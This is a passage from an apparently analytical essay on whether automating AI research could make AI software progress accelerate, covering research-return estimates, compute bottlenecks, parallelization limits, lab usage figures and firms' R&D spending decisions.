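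The two studies' findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a firm's research stock doubles every decade, and each doubling at first adds about 3.5 per cent to its revenue. Forty years later the firm has 16 times as much research, and a doubling now adds 7 per cent. Ando and colleagues would find that research had become twice as effective, while Bloom and colleagues would find that research productivity had fallen to an eighth of its starting level, because the firm needs 16 times as much research to grow twice as fast.

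Ando and colleagues' equation also implies that a firm can't keep growing on a constant research budget. Eventually, each year's research would only replace what had become obsolete, and its stock of research would stop growing. The disagreement is therefore mainly about why companies have to keep spending more.

Why returns are diminishing matters to a firm that hopes to accelerate. If good ideas are running out, *b* is high and keeping secrets won't help. If rivals are making its products obsolete, the firm may still have excellent research methods but lose the sales that pay for using them. That lowers *e*, and a longer lead over rivals would help restore it.

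Some evidence suggests that ideas remain plentiful. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research had risen. But a company can divide one invention among several patents, so more patents needn't mean more ideas. Ando and colleagues' results have a similar weakness, because a firm's revenue can rise when it gains the power to charge more. They never observed obsolescence directly, and the elasticity was highest among market leaders. Rivalry probably explains part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues found in companies. It is a less convincing explanation for crop yields, which don't fall when a competitor releases a better seed.

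### Why chips kept improving anyway

Diminishing returns mean that each additional unit of research adds less than the last, but this alone doesn't determine how fast a technology will improve. A participant in the LessWrong thread noted that diminishing returns were common over the past few centuries, yet people achieved more than ever before.

Suppose research productivity halves each time a technology doubles. If research effort stays the same over each doubling, the growth rate halves. If effort doubles, the growth rate stays the same, and if effort quadruples, the growth rate doubles. Runaway progress is therefore possible even with severe diminishing returns, as long as improvements in the technology bring in enough extra research.

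Chipmaking shows how much more research steady progress can require. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 35 per cent growth a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, and found that it had risen 18-fold. The estimate ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of diversified companies' research they counted.

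Chips also improve the tools used to design them, as the former Intel employee told Yudkowsky. Bloom and colleagues' figure already reflects this effect. They count the dollars spent on computers, regardless of the computers' speed, so faster computers raise measured research productivity. That productivity still fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up its pace of improvement by spending more on research.

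Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled about four times. The returns to research effort, *r*, were therefore about 5, which is very high. Yet progress stayed steady, because research effort grew only about a fifth as fast as chip density. For the industry to accelerate through its own success, each 10 per cent improvement in chips would have had to raise research effort by more than 2 per cent. Some of the increase in research effort came from a growing world economy, so the industry's own progress contributed even less to it than these figures suggest.

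### Why the threshold for AI software is 1

AI could connect technology and research effort much more tightly. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a simplified model in which AI systems do all the research and the number of computers stays fixed.

One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers show how to run AI researchers on half the computing power. The same computers can now run two AI researchers. The next doubling in efficiency will take them three months if it requires six papers, or a month and a half if it requires three.

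| Papers needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 0.6 |
| Twice as many | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 1 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 1.7 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Progress speeds up only in the last, because the number of AI researchers doubles each time while the work they have to do less than doubles. This is why the threshold is 1 when *e* is 1. The chip industry's *r* of 5 was slightly below its threshold, which was high because its research effort grew much more slowly than its technology.

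Nobody can observe *r* in fully automated research yet, so researchers infer it from the past. If efficiency has doubled six times while research effort has doubled four times, *r* is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. This works if efficiency grew at a steady rate, because the extra effort must then have exactly offset the growing difficulty. If progress sped up or slowed down, the ratio is only approximate.

### What the estimates for AI say

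Efficiency in these estimates usually means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability. Forethought relied mainly on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which used the number of researchers in the field as the input. Epoch AI's central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for related kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

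Forethought then adjusted these figures by judgment. Training efficiency leaves out some improvements, such as better tools built around a finished model and abilities that earlier models lacked, so Forethought raised its best guess for *r* to between 1 and 4. But researchers had also used more and more computing power over the years that Epoch AI studied. Forethought therefore lowered its guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stays fixed, which means progress could either speed up or slow down.

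*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. Only one of the three 90 per cent ranges is entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at about 1. They use an estimate that the algorithmic efficiency of language models triples every year, and assume that research effort has also tripled every year.

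| Estimate | Technology | What counts as research input | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Forethought | Image recognition | Researchers in the field | 1.4 |
| Forethought's best guess | AI software, with fixed computing power | AI research labor | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues | Three areas of AI research | People who have published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and computing power | About 1 |

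Much of the difference comes from what counts as research input. Ho and Whitfill counted only people, while Cunningham and colleagues also include experimental compute, the computing power companies use to test ideas. When researchers and computers increase together, counting only the researchers attributes the computers' contribution to them, which makes *r* too high. Chan and colleagues make the same criticism of the existing estimates and add that some inventions, including the transformer, bring large gains only in models trained with a lot of computing power.

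Counting every input solves this problem but changes what *r* means. An *r* of 1 would mean that efficiency doubles if a company doubles both its staff and its computers. Doubling the researchers alone would raise efficiency by less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If researchers also contribute a third of the research effort, doubling them would eventually raise efficiency by only about 26 per cent. The *r* for research labor alone would be about a third, far below the threshold.

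The estimate of about 1 depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list other studies that put the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency between 1.5-fold, for small models, and 10-fold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, those figures give an *r* of 0.4 and 2.1. The tripling figure is partly a guess, because outsiders don't know how AI companies divide their research spending. It also leaves out the computing power used to run AI systems as research assistants. That amount was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding inside the company had grown 100-fold in six months.

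Averaged over the three areas, Chan and colleagues' figures give *L* = 1.40 and *b* = 1.01. This *L* is peculiar, because a value above 1 would mean that researchers working at the same time help one another more than they get in one another's way. Some economists allow for this, but the data may be unable to separate the two exponents, because steady growth reveals only their ratio. If *L* is really 1 and the ratio is right, *b* is about 0.72. Automated research would still accelerate, but more slowly, because *m* would be 0.28 instead of 0.39.

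Other errors could make the estimate of *r* too low. Counting researchers treats them all as equal, but even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to do what one brilliant researcher can. If better AI systems have better ideas as well as costing less to run, each improvement adds more to research than the count suggests. On balance, an *r* somewhat above 1 seems plausible for AI research when computing power grows too, but the case is much weaker if only research labor grows.

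### From an industry to one firm

All these estimates describe whole fields, and a company inside a field can face very different returns. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the chip industry's research in 1971. By 2014 its relevant research had grown 347-fold, while the industry's had grown 18-fold. The same improvement in chips therefore gives an *r* of about 5 when measured against the industry's research and about 2.5 when measured against Intel's alone. The lower figure is misleading because it credits Intel's small research team of 1971 with progress that other companies helped to produce.

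Suppose an AI company does a tenth of the research in a field where everyone learns from everyone else and *r* is 1.4. If the whole field doubles its research, the technology eventually becomes about 2.6 times as good. If only this company doubles its research, the field's total rises by a tenth and the technology improves by about 14 per cent. The company's own *r* is then about 0.14 for small increases, so it cannot accelerate by itself.

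This changes if the company's research becomes large compared with everyone else's. Suppose it automates its work and increases its research a hundredfold while its rivals' research stays the same. It now does more than nine-tenths of all the research in the field, so the field's *r* becomes a reasonable guide to the company's. A small company and a dominant one can therefore get very different returns from doubling their own research, even when ideas are equally hard for both to find.

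Working alone also has advantages. If five competing companies secretly discover the same training method, the field does the same work five times, which lowers the *r* that researchers measure. One company doing all the research could avoid this waste. But five companies may try different approaches, while a single research director might put everyone on the same wrong one. Evidence from a competitive industry can't show which effect is larger.

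### When extra researchers stop helping

Even a favorable *r* may not be enough for runaway progress, because the estimates assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't hold for very large numbers of researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

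Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which rises as tools improve. If the factory had an accurate simulator, for example, engineers could test many changes at the same time without stopping the production line. Trammell thinks the ceiling has usually risen fast enough in the past that the shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers much faster than the tools for dividing up their work improve.

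In the growth model, suppose that a firm's research input rises in proportion to its know-how, but the number of researchers it can use at once rises only in proportion to *A*^*p*. Once the firm has more researchers than it can use, *p* replaces *e* in the equation, and *m* becomes *L* × *p* − *b*. The accelerating firm with *L* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 has an *r* of 2. If *p* is at least 1, its *m* stays at 0.5. If *p* is 0.75, *m* falls to 0.25, and the firm accelerates more slowly. If *p* is 0.5, *m* falls to 0, and the firm grows at a steady rate despite its high *r*.

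Two things limit how much AI research speeds up when a company adds computers or researchers. First, some experiments have steps that must happen in order, such as the stages of a training run. More computers let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten that sequence. Second, researchers have to choose different problems, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Bloom and colleagues note that duplication is likely to be worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Automated research would probably expand suddenly, whereas past estimates of *L* come mostly from gradual growth.

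AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because a company can copy an AI along with everything it knows. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal when AIs take over from human researchers. But that would be a one-time increase, and acceleration requires the ceiling to keep rising. Copies of the same model also currently tend to produce similar ideas, so a thousand of them may propose much the same experiment.

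Nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as reducing the time needed to train a small language model, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed period. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far a company can raise that limit by investing in such tools.

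## What changes when AI does a firm's research

A company with human researchers usually has to sell better products before it can afford more research. If a company's researchers are the AI systems it sells, a model that is better at research can start work on its successor as soon as its training ends, before any customer has paid for it.

Efficiency gains take effect just as quickly, because the same computers can run more copies of the AI the same day. In the growth model, *e* measures how strongly research input responds to know-how. It was about 0.41 in the example of a firm that had to earn its research budget through sales. If AI systems do all the research and the company uses every efficiency gain to run more of them, *e* is about 1 before the company sells anything.

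Chan and colleagues estimated how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues treat that amount as one researcher's working day. This gives an estimate of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's models, and that no computing power is used to serve customers. Even a hundredth of the lowest figure would be 20,000 researchers, while the leading companies employ only thousands.

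### The loop in three links

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and if the three multiply to more than 1, the company has runaway progress.

| Link | What the number means | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort to algorithms | Doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of research effort (*r*) | About 1 |
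| Algorithms to capability | Points of capability for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, times 100 | About 6.5 |
| Capability to research effort | Proportional rise in research effort for each extra point | About 0.09 |

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Cunningham and colleagues got the value of 6.5 by comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, assuming better algorithms help a model as much as more computing power does.

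Gaining one point therefore takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. When *r* is 1, further gains become harder to find, so the company needs 15 per cent more research effort to keep the same pace. Progress stays steady if a model that scores one point higher provides that increase by itself, and speeds up if it provides more. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

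### Where the figure of 9 per cent comes from

Nobody has measured the last link directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from a survey. They started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its programming tool Claude Code. Studies at the time hadn't established that AI made engineers more productive, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 is about 0.6. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

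The result is sensitive to each of these assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Product of the three links |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 0.6 |
| Engineers became twice as productive, not four times | 0.3 |
| Researchers' work is only a third of research effort, and the rest is computing power | 0.2 |
| Productivity tripled over the latest eight points alone | 0.9 |
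| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 |

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and people's difficulty in judging how much AI helps them. METR's own survey of technical workers produced figures of 1.4 to 2. Research also needs computing power, so faster engineers don't speed it up in proportion.

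It is unclear how much faster research would go. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that overall AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic has estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the gain it observes, or a speed-up of roughly 40 times. Redwood Research thinks a speed-up that large would do much more than double progress.

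Code output is easy to count, but a rise in it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out that if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total output only so far. An engineer who used to spend half the week coding could at most double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that AI has also taken over much of the other work, or that engineers now write a lot of code that wouldn't have been worth their time before.

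The main reason to expect a higher figure is that 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If this pattern continues, the newest points help researchers more than the average point does, and the product could pass 1 even if ideas stay just as hard to find.

A faster rise in the index wouldn't by itself show that this had happened. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two. But the speed-up began in April 2024, when AI was still contributing little to research, and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

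### How much of the research AI already does

According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. AI's share of code can overstate its share of research, because writing code is only one part of research and was among the first parts that AI could do.

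OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI system working on a task. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's total working time. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. One researcher in ten uses more than $7,000 a day.

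These figures measure research inputs better than outputs, since an agent can run for eight hours and fail. OpenAI found that success rates rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing power than before. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures do.

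*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which is a harder part of research. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test decided what to try, and a separate coding agent wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the result. Every model used the same coding agent, to keep differences in programming skill out of the comparison. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt as the baseline.

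Results are expressed as a saving in computing power, so a model that reaches the expert's score with half as much counts as twice as good. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the experts. For the leading models, this multiple has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The three-month estimate has a wide 95 per cent interval, from 1.7 to 5 months. The models' final scores also rose, but without a similar change in pace. Where further gains are hard to get, a slightly better score can be worth a lot of computing power, so the three-month figure may exaggerate how fast the models' judgement is improving.

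*TasteVal* supplies the problem, whereas a research director has to choose it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested something closer to that choice by having models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's own tests of smaller decisions, Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the previous year's models. Current models therefore seem better at deciding what to do next within a project than at deciding which project to fund.

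### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need computers to test their ideas, just as human researchers do. A company that suddenly has a hundred times as many researchers won't have a hundred times as many chips. How much this limits progress depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which here is the percentage by which companies raise computing power per researcher when wages rise 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a company short of one can use more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research effort. The table shows research effort at a company where the two inputs start out equally important and only the number of researchers rises.

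| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times the effort | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data covers wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power for 27 combinations of company and year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. That response gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing power a minor obstacle.

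Their other model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. It assumes that a useful experiment must be nearly as large as the largest models of the day. Those models kept growing, so each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. With this assumption, the same data give an elasticity of about zero. On that estimate, a million extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without more chips. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help either, because they make the experiments and the largest models cheaper in the same proportion.

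We can't tell from the data which model is right. Companies don't publish what they spend on experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make the second result badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The first result is sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

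Companies could test this bottleneck by giving teams different amounts of labor and computing power and comparing their progress. For now, the best reason for optimism about it is that researchers can already predict some results for large models from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed reduction in experiment size gives only a one-time boost. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep learning more from smaller experiments, which is roughly the skill that *TasteVal* measures.

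If many discoveries, like the transformer, help only in large models, a company that stopped adding chips would get less and less from new discoveries. However, companies may have found mostly improvements of this kind because they were building ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for improvements that work with that supply, as university laboratories do now.

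### Work that still needs people

The work people still do limits how much automation can speed up research. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes ten times as fast, and improving the AI's share of the work cannot raise that limit. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Very little of the output from the company's coding agents was high-level planning.

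Such limits can produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate for a while, but even if that process comes to need no computing power, the total needed falls only by half. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Software that already gets half the possible work out of a chip can improve only twofold.

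METR saw something like a spurt in an experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labor costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent increase in training speed. AI agents found their first improvements for less than that, but made hardly any further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly collect the fruit within reach. The result comes from a single agent run on a problem that people had already worked on intensively, so better models may make much more progress.

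A company can also keep moving the limit by automating more of the work. According to Chan and colleagues, theoretical models allow an intelligence explosion even when some tasks are hard to automate, provided that automation advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. Nobody has data on which tasks will be automated last.

### Data and training time

Progress in AI depends on data as well as algorithms, and the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. Some researchers think most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in choosing and producing data. Companies now have models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works where a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and programming. It also suits much of AI research, where a computer can test whether a change makes training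 faster. It works less well in biology, where an experiment may take weeks.

The largest training runs take three months or more. Ord's point about generation time applies, since a company that trains four generations of models a year can build on a new model's gains only four times in that year. To progress tenfold in a year, it would have to make each generation about 1.8 times as good as the last. Progress could still accelerate if the improvement from one generation to the next grew.

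The company could shorten the wait in two ways. It can keep improving a model after its main training or give it better tools, both of which take less time than training a new model. It can also use gains in algorithmic efficiency to shorten training, as Forethought suggests. But if efficiency doubles, the company can train either an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but not both.

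### Ten times the pace within a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation if none of these bottlenecks mattered. They assume that research labor grows in proportion to software quality, and their average values for *L* and *b* give an *m* of 0.39. Each doubling in software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate based on recent progress, software improves ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 17 months.

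The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are favorable. If *L* is 1 and *r* stays the same, as seems possible, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead. That change is modest, and the supply of computing power matters much more. If labor contributes only a third of research effort, the number of chips stays fixed, and the *L* of 1.40 describes labor and computing power together, the exponent on labor falls to about 0.47. Then *m* becomes negative, and each doubling takes about 45 per cent longer than the last. Full automation would still give the company a large one-time gain from the extra researchers, but its progress would then slow.

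Training time is also a problem for the projection. The third doubling would take about 2.6 months, already less time than a long training run takes today, and the ninth would take about two weeks. The company would have to fit several doublings into each run or get most of its gains without training new models from scratch.

The 17 months begin only when AI can do all the research, which hasn't happened yet. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and estimate that models will be able to complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Forecasters METR consulted in August 2025 were more doubtful about the consequences. The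 median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave an 8 per cent chance.

### Better at AI research, or better at everything

The three-link condition concerns only the abilities that help improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad ones, which determine how useful a model is in the rest of the economy. A company could have runaway progress in its algorithms while its models improved slowly at running a factory or negotiating a contract.

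Suppose the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by 25 per cent each time efficiency doubles. If each doubling adds 20 per cent less broad capability than the one before, broad capability improves at a constant pace. If each adds 30 per cent less, broad capability improves more and more slowly, even though the algorithms improve faster and faster.

Narrow progress would still have value. The easiest abilities to improve this way are those a computer can check, including much of programming and mathematics, and many customers would pay for them. Narrow progress could also become broad. A system designed only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, and a model with that ability could pick up other skills quickly.

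### Closed research or wide deployment

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that a company can't get broad capability by doing AI research in isolation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but expects an isolated company to end up with models that score extremely well on its own tests but perform disappointingly outside the company.

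So far, models have been good at what they have practiced. The internet contained a vast amount of actual programming work for them to learn from, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. A model that has read everything about a board game can write well about strategy and still play badly. Learning faster from each example doesn't help if the company has no examples, which Reed says is the case for most valuable tasks.

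Reed raises two objections to the idea that AI researchers could simulate the missing practice. First, a company can't tell whether a simulation teaches the right thing unless it can compare the results with reality. Even in programming, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known test. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will respond to a new product.

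Reed applies the same reasoning to the hope that AI researchers will invent a model that learns on the job as people do. Reed says they would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method works best. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because a company could test learning methods on games, unfamiliar programming languages and old scientific data kept out of training. Human learning, too, carries over to situations that nobody practiced. Such tests might be good enough to find a method that works on real problems, even if they couldn't prove that it would.

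There is little evidence on either side. Reed offers examples and calls some of the claims guesses, and nobody has yet run the closed project that would test them. The argument is strongest for work that depends on other people's reactions, such as selling or governing. It is weakest for AI research, where the company is its own customer, so it does little to rule out narrow runaway progress.

The dispute is partly about how much a company loses by keeping its best models to itself. If Reed is right, a company that did so, like Hanson's UberTool, would cut itself off from the problems it needs to learn from. It could compromise by selling an older model and using what it learns from customers to train the one it keeps, though it wouldn't see how the better model failed in real use.

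Customers would also gain bargaining power, because a hospital or manufacturer with records of how its work is done would own something that an AI company couldn't produce in a data center. Reed suggests that AI companies may respond by entering industries themselves, one at a time, to get the experience directly. That would resemble UberTool's plan to take over most industries, except that the company would have to enter each industry to become good at it, and could improve only as fast as factories open and customers place orders.

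## How a firm decides what to spend on research

A company must decide how much research to fund, even if that research could speed up later research. The simplest case is a single firm whose rivals copy its results after a while but don't change their own budgets in response. If the firm wants only profit, it should increase research spending until the last dollar earns back just one dollar, after allowing for delay and risk.

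Suppose a project costs $1 and has an 80 per cent chance of earning $1.50 in three years. The expected payoff is $1.20, but an investor who could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere would value that at only 90 cents today. The firm should turn the project down, even if customers and other companies would gain another $5 from it, because the firm receives none of that gain.

### Why firms do less research than society would want

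A firm that keeps only part of the value its research creates spends less on research than would be best for society, and a modest drop in the share it keeps can cut its budget a great deal. Suppose the total value of a firm's research, in billions of dollars, is 20 times the square root of what it spends. Society does best if the firm spends $100 billion, because at that point another dollar of research creates a dollar of value. A firm that keeps half the value would spend $25 billion, and one that keeps a fifth would spend $4 billion. If returns diminished faster, the budget would be less sensitive to the share the firm keeps.

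In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, Jones and Williams (1997) estimated the gap for whole economies. They imagine moving one unit of output from consumption to research this year, then cutting next year's research just enough to bring knowledge back to its old path. Society's return is the extra consumption next year. Earlier studies had estimated this return at about 28 per cent a year when they counted only the industry that did the research, and at nearly 100 per cent when they also counted the industries that used the results. Jones and Williams show that, if anything, such estimates are too low, because they leave out some of the ways knowledge helps later research.

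Society should keep adding research until its return falls to that of ordinary capital, which Jones and Williams take to be 7 per cent. In their model, the return is roughly inversely proportional to research's share of the economy, so lowering it from a conservative estimate of 30 per cent to 7 would take a little over four times as much research. The version they published the next year (Jones and Williams 1998) gives a more cautious "at least two to four times".

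*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, 2020) estimates the return on research without tracing who gained from which invention. It calculates what would happen if the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed the same projects. The country would save the 2.7 per cent of GDP that it spends on research, but it would reach every later level of productivity a year late and so be about 1.8 per cent poorer from then on. If people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, that permanent loss is worth 36 per cent of a year's GDP, or $13.30 for every dollar saved.

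That baseline credits research with all growth in productivity and assumes immediate results. A ten-year delay reduces the benefit to $8.10. If there is no delay but the calculation includes spending on the new machines and buildings that put ideas to use, the benefit is between $4 and $5.30. Jones and Summers consider about $5 conservative and think better measurement of new products and longer lives could raise it to $10 or $20.

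These are averages over all research, but a firm decides whether to spend the next dollar. Jones and Summers argue that the next dollar may return nearly as much, because people are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. They cite a prominent venture capital firm whose partners' first scores for start-ups barely predicted the returns. A company that can rank its projects accurately will already have funded the best ones, so its next project will be worse than average.

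In almost every version of the model in *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999), private firms do too little research, mainly because customers keep so much of the value of a new product. Later researchers also build on the work without paying for it. Two other forces push firms to do too much research. Several firms may duplicate the same project, and a new product earns some of its profit by replacing an old one that was nearly as good. These forces lead to too much research overall only when duplication is very heavy and interest rates are also very high.

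AI seems to fit this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments in which people said how much money they would want for giving up chatbots. The value to users was far greater than the companies' revenue.

A firm keeps more of the benefit of a discovery when the discovery improves its own later research. In the models of Jones and Williams, each research firm is so small that its discoveries only help later research done by others. But an AI company that finds a cheaper way to run experiments uses it in its own next project. If the discovery saves 5 per cent of a $10 billion research budget, the company keeps $500 million without selling anything. The more of a field's research one company does, the closer its interest comes to society's on this point. It still doesn't count the value that goes to customers when it decides what to spend.

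### A $10 billion research program

Suppose an AI company can spend $10 billion on a program that will produce a better model. The model adds $20 billion a year to gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers) until rivals match it and competition removes the extra profit.

| Lead over rivals | Extra gross profit | Left after paying for the research |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $5 billion | −$5 billion |
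| 6 months | $10 billion | 0 |
| 12 months | $20 billion | $10 billion |

The company breaks even with a six-month lead if the profit comes immediately and success is certain. If it has to wait a year for the profit and its investors want a 15 per cent return, it needs a lead of nearly seven months. If the program also has only an even chance of working, it needs about fourteen months.

The company can reduce the risk by running small experiments before it commits to the full program. Suppose it expects a twelve-month lead and an even chance of success, and that success would bring in $20 billion. Paying the whole $10 billion at the start gives an expected profit of zero. If $1 billion of experiments would reveal whether the program will work, the company can pay the other $9 billion only if the results are favorable. Its expected profit is then half of $11 billion ($20 billion minus $9 billion),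 minus the $1 billion spent on experiments, or $4.5 billion. Cheap experiments can therefore make a program worthwhile without improving the model it produces or lengthening the company's lead.

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about three to seven months on most measures, and the leading closed models are even closer to one another. With leads that short, the program would lose money or barely make a profit. The example understates the return in one respect, because some customers would stay after a rival catches up. A bank that has spent months building its software around one model may stay for another year. If half the extra profit continued for six months after a three-month lead ended, the program would earn $10 billion in total and break even.

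### Faster progress changes the gain and the lead

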